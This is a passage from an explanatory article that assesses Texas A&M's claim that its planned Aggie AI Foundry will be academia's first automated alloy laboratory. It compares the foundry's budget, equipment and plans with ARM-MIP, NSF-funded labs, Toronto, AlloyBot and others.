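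Arróyave called ARM-MIP "the first self-driving laboratory for metallurgy as a user facility". That claim covers only laboratories open to outsiders, and nobody has said the foundry will be one, so the foundry could still be the first that isn't a user facility. But ARM-MIP is also at a university, so if it starts work before the foundry, the foundry will not be academia's first automated alloy laboratory. The university has not published an opening date for either.

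### What the two budgets can buy

ARM-MIP's grant is about 12 times the foundry's. It averages $4.15 million a year, so the foundry's $2 million would fund ARM-MIP for less than six months. The four machines that Karaman and Arróyave wanted in 2023 were priced at $1.45 million in total, which is 6% of ARM-MIP's grant and 73% of the foundry's.

Staff are the other large cost. If an engineer cost the university, for illustration, $150,000 a year including benefits, two engineers would cost $900,000 over three years. Together with the 2023 machines, that comes to $2.35 million, not counting robot repairs or raw metals such as tungsten. The foundry could probably afford a robotic melter, some sample preparation and a hardness tester, with one or two people to run them. Without more money or borrowed equipment, it seems unable to afford a line that also forges, heat-treats and cuts tensile specimens.

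Some of that equipment may be nearby. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the Crucible, a teaching workshop that the Woods also paid for, will have induction melting and heat-treatment furnaces, a metal 3D printer, forging equipment and several microscopes. The university has not said that the foundry will use any of it. If it did, people would have to carry samples to the workshop and wait for undergraduates to finish using the equipment, so the foundry would no longer be fully automated.

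The foundry's $2 million grant is also small next to what the federal government committed to automated laboratories in 2026. Penn State reported in July that the NSF was investing $380 million in a network of 20 AI-run laboratories that researchers can program remotely. The Astera Institute, a non-profit, added $20 million. Penn State will receive $20 million over four years, ten times the foundry's grant, for a laboratory that will grow thin films for electronics. The $50 million for Texas and Wisconsin brings the NSF's total to $430 million.

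The network belongs to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI for scientific discovery. Texas A&M has four projects in it (Texas A&M, 2026). The foundry's private grant has an advantage over this federal money because the team doesn't have to share its machines with the whole country, so it could spend six months getting a robot to load a press without turning away outside users.

### The readings under which the claim holds

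The table compares the university laboratories. For those that don't exist yet, it gives the plans.

| Laboratory | Metal samples | Temperature | Work for the robots | Does software choose the alloys? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggie AI Foundry | New alloys, form not stated | Up to 3,000 °C | Mixing, melting, testing | Yes | Planned, $2 million grant |
| ARM-MIP | Melted and shaped alloys | Not stated | Melting, shaping, heat treatment, testing | Yes | Funded, no opening date |
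| Toronto | Printed alloys | Tests at up to 1,000 °C | Printing, some testing | Yes | Running |
| AlloyBot | Arc-melted buttons | Has melted alloys with tantalum | Weighing, melting | Not yet | Melter running |
| Hard Materials Lab | Metals, ceramics, composites | Not stated | Not specified | Not specified | Funded, first users in 2028 |
| AIMD-L | Foils that people make | Mostly room temperature | Testing | Possible, no search reported | Running |

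The claim as worded under the headline is probably already false, because the Toronto group has used AI and an automated printer to develop and test new alloys at a university. Texas A&M could reply that Toronto's laboratory is not fully automated, but it would then have to show that the foundry will run without people. It has published nothing about how the robots will prepare samples for testing.

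The longer version of the claim is better supported. No university laboratory in the table can currently take a new refractory alloy from the software's suggestion to a finished test without people. If the foundry opened now and did this, it would have a good case for being the first in academia.

The strength of the case for calling the foundry the first of its kind depends on what the 3,000 °C figure refers to. It is probably the temperature at which the foundry will melt its alloys. If so, AlloyBot already works in the same range, and only the testing and the link to the software would be new. If the foundry will instead test solid alloys at up to 3,000 °C, nothing else in the table comes close.

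The university limits its claim to academia, which also leaves out government laboratories and companies. Los Alamos has a robotic melter ready to license, and Japan's NIMS has one that makes half-gram samples. Companies are harder to judge from outside, because a firm with a good new alloy has good reason to patent it or keep it secret before describing the machine that found it. A company could therefore already run a complete laboratory of this kind, and the university's claim would still be true.

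More immediately, two other projects could open before the foundry. Wisconsin has a working melter and needs to connect it to the rest of its system. ARM-MIP, which Karaman and Arróyave also lead, has 12 times the foundry's funding. The foundry is smaller and may be simpler to build, so it could still open before both.
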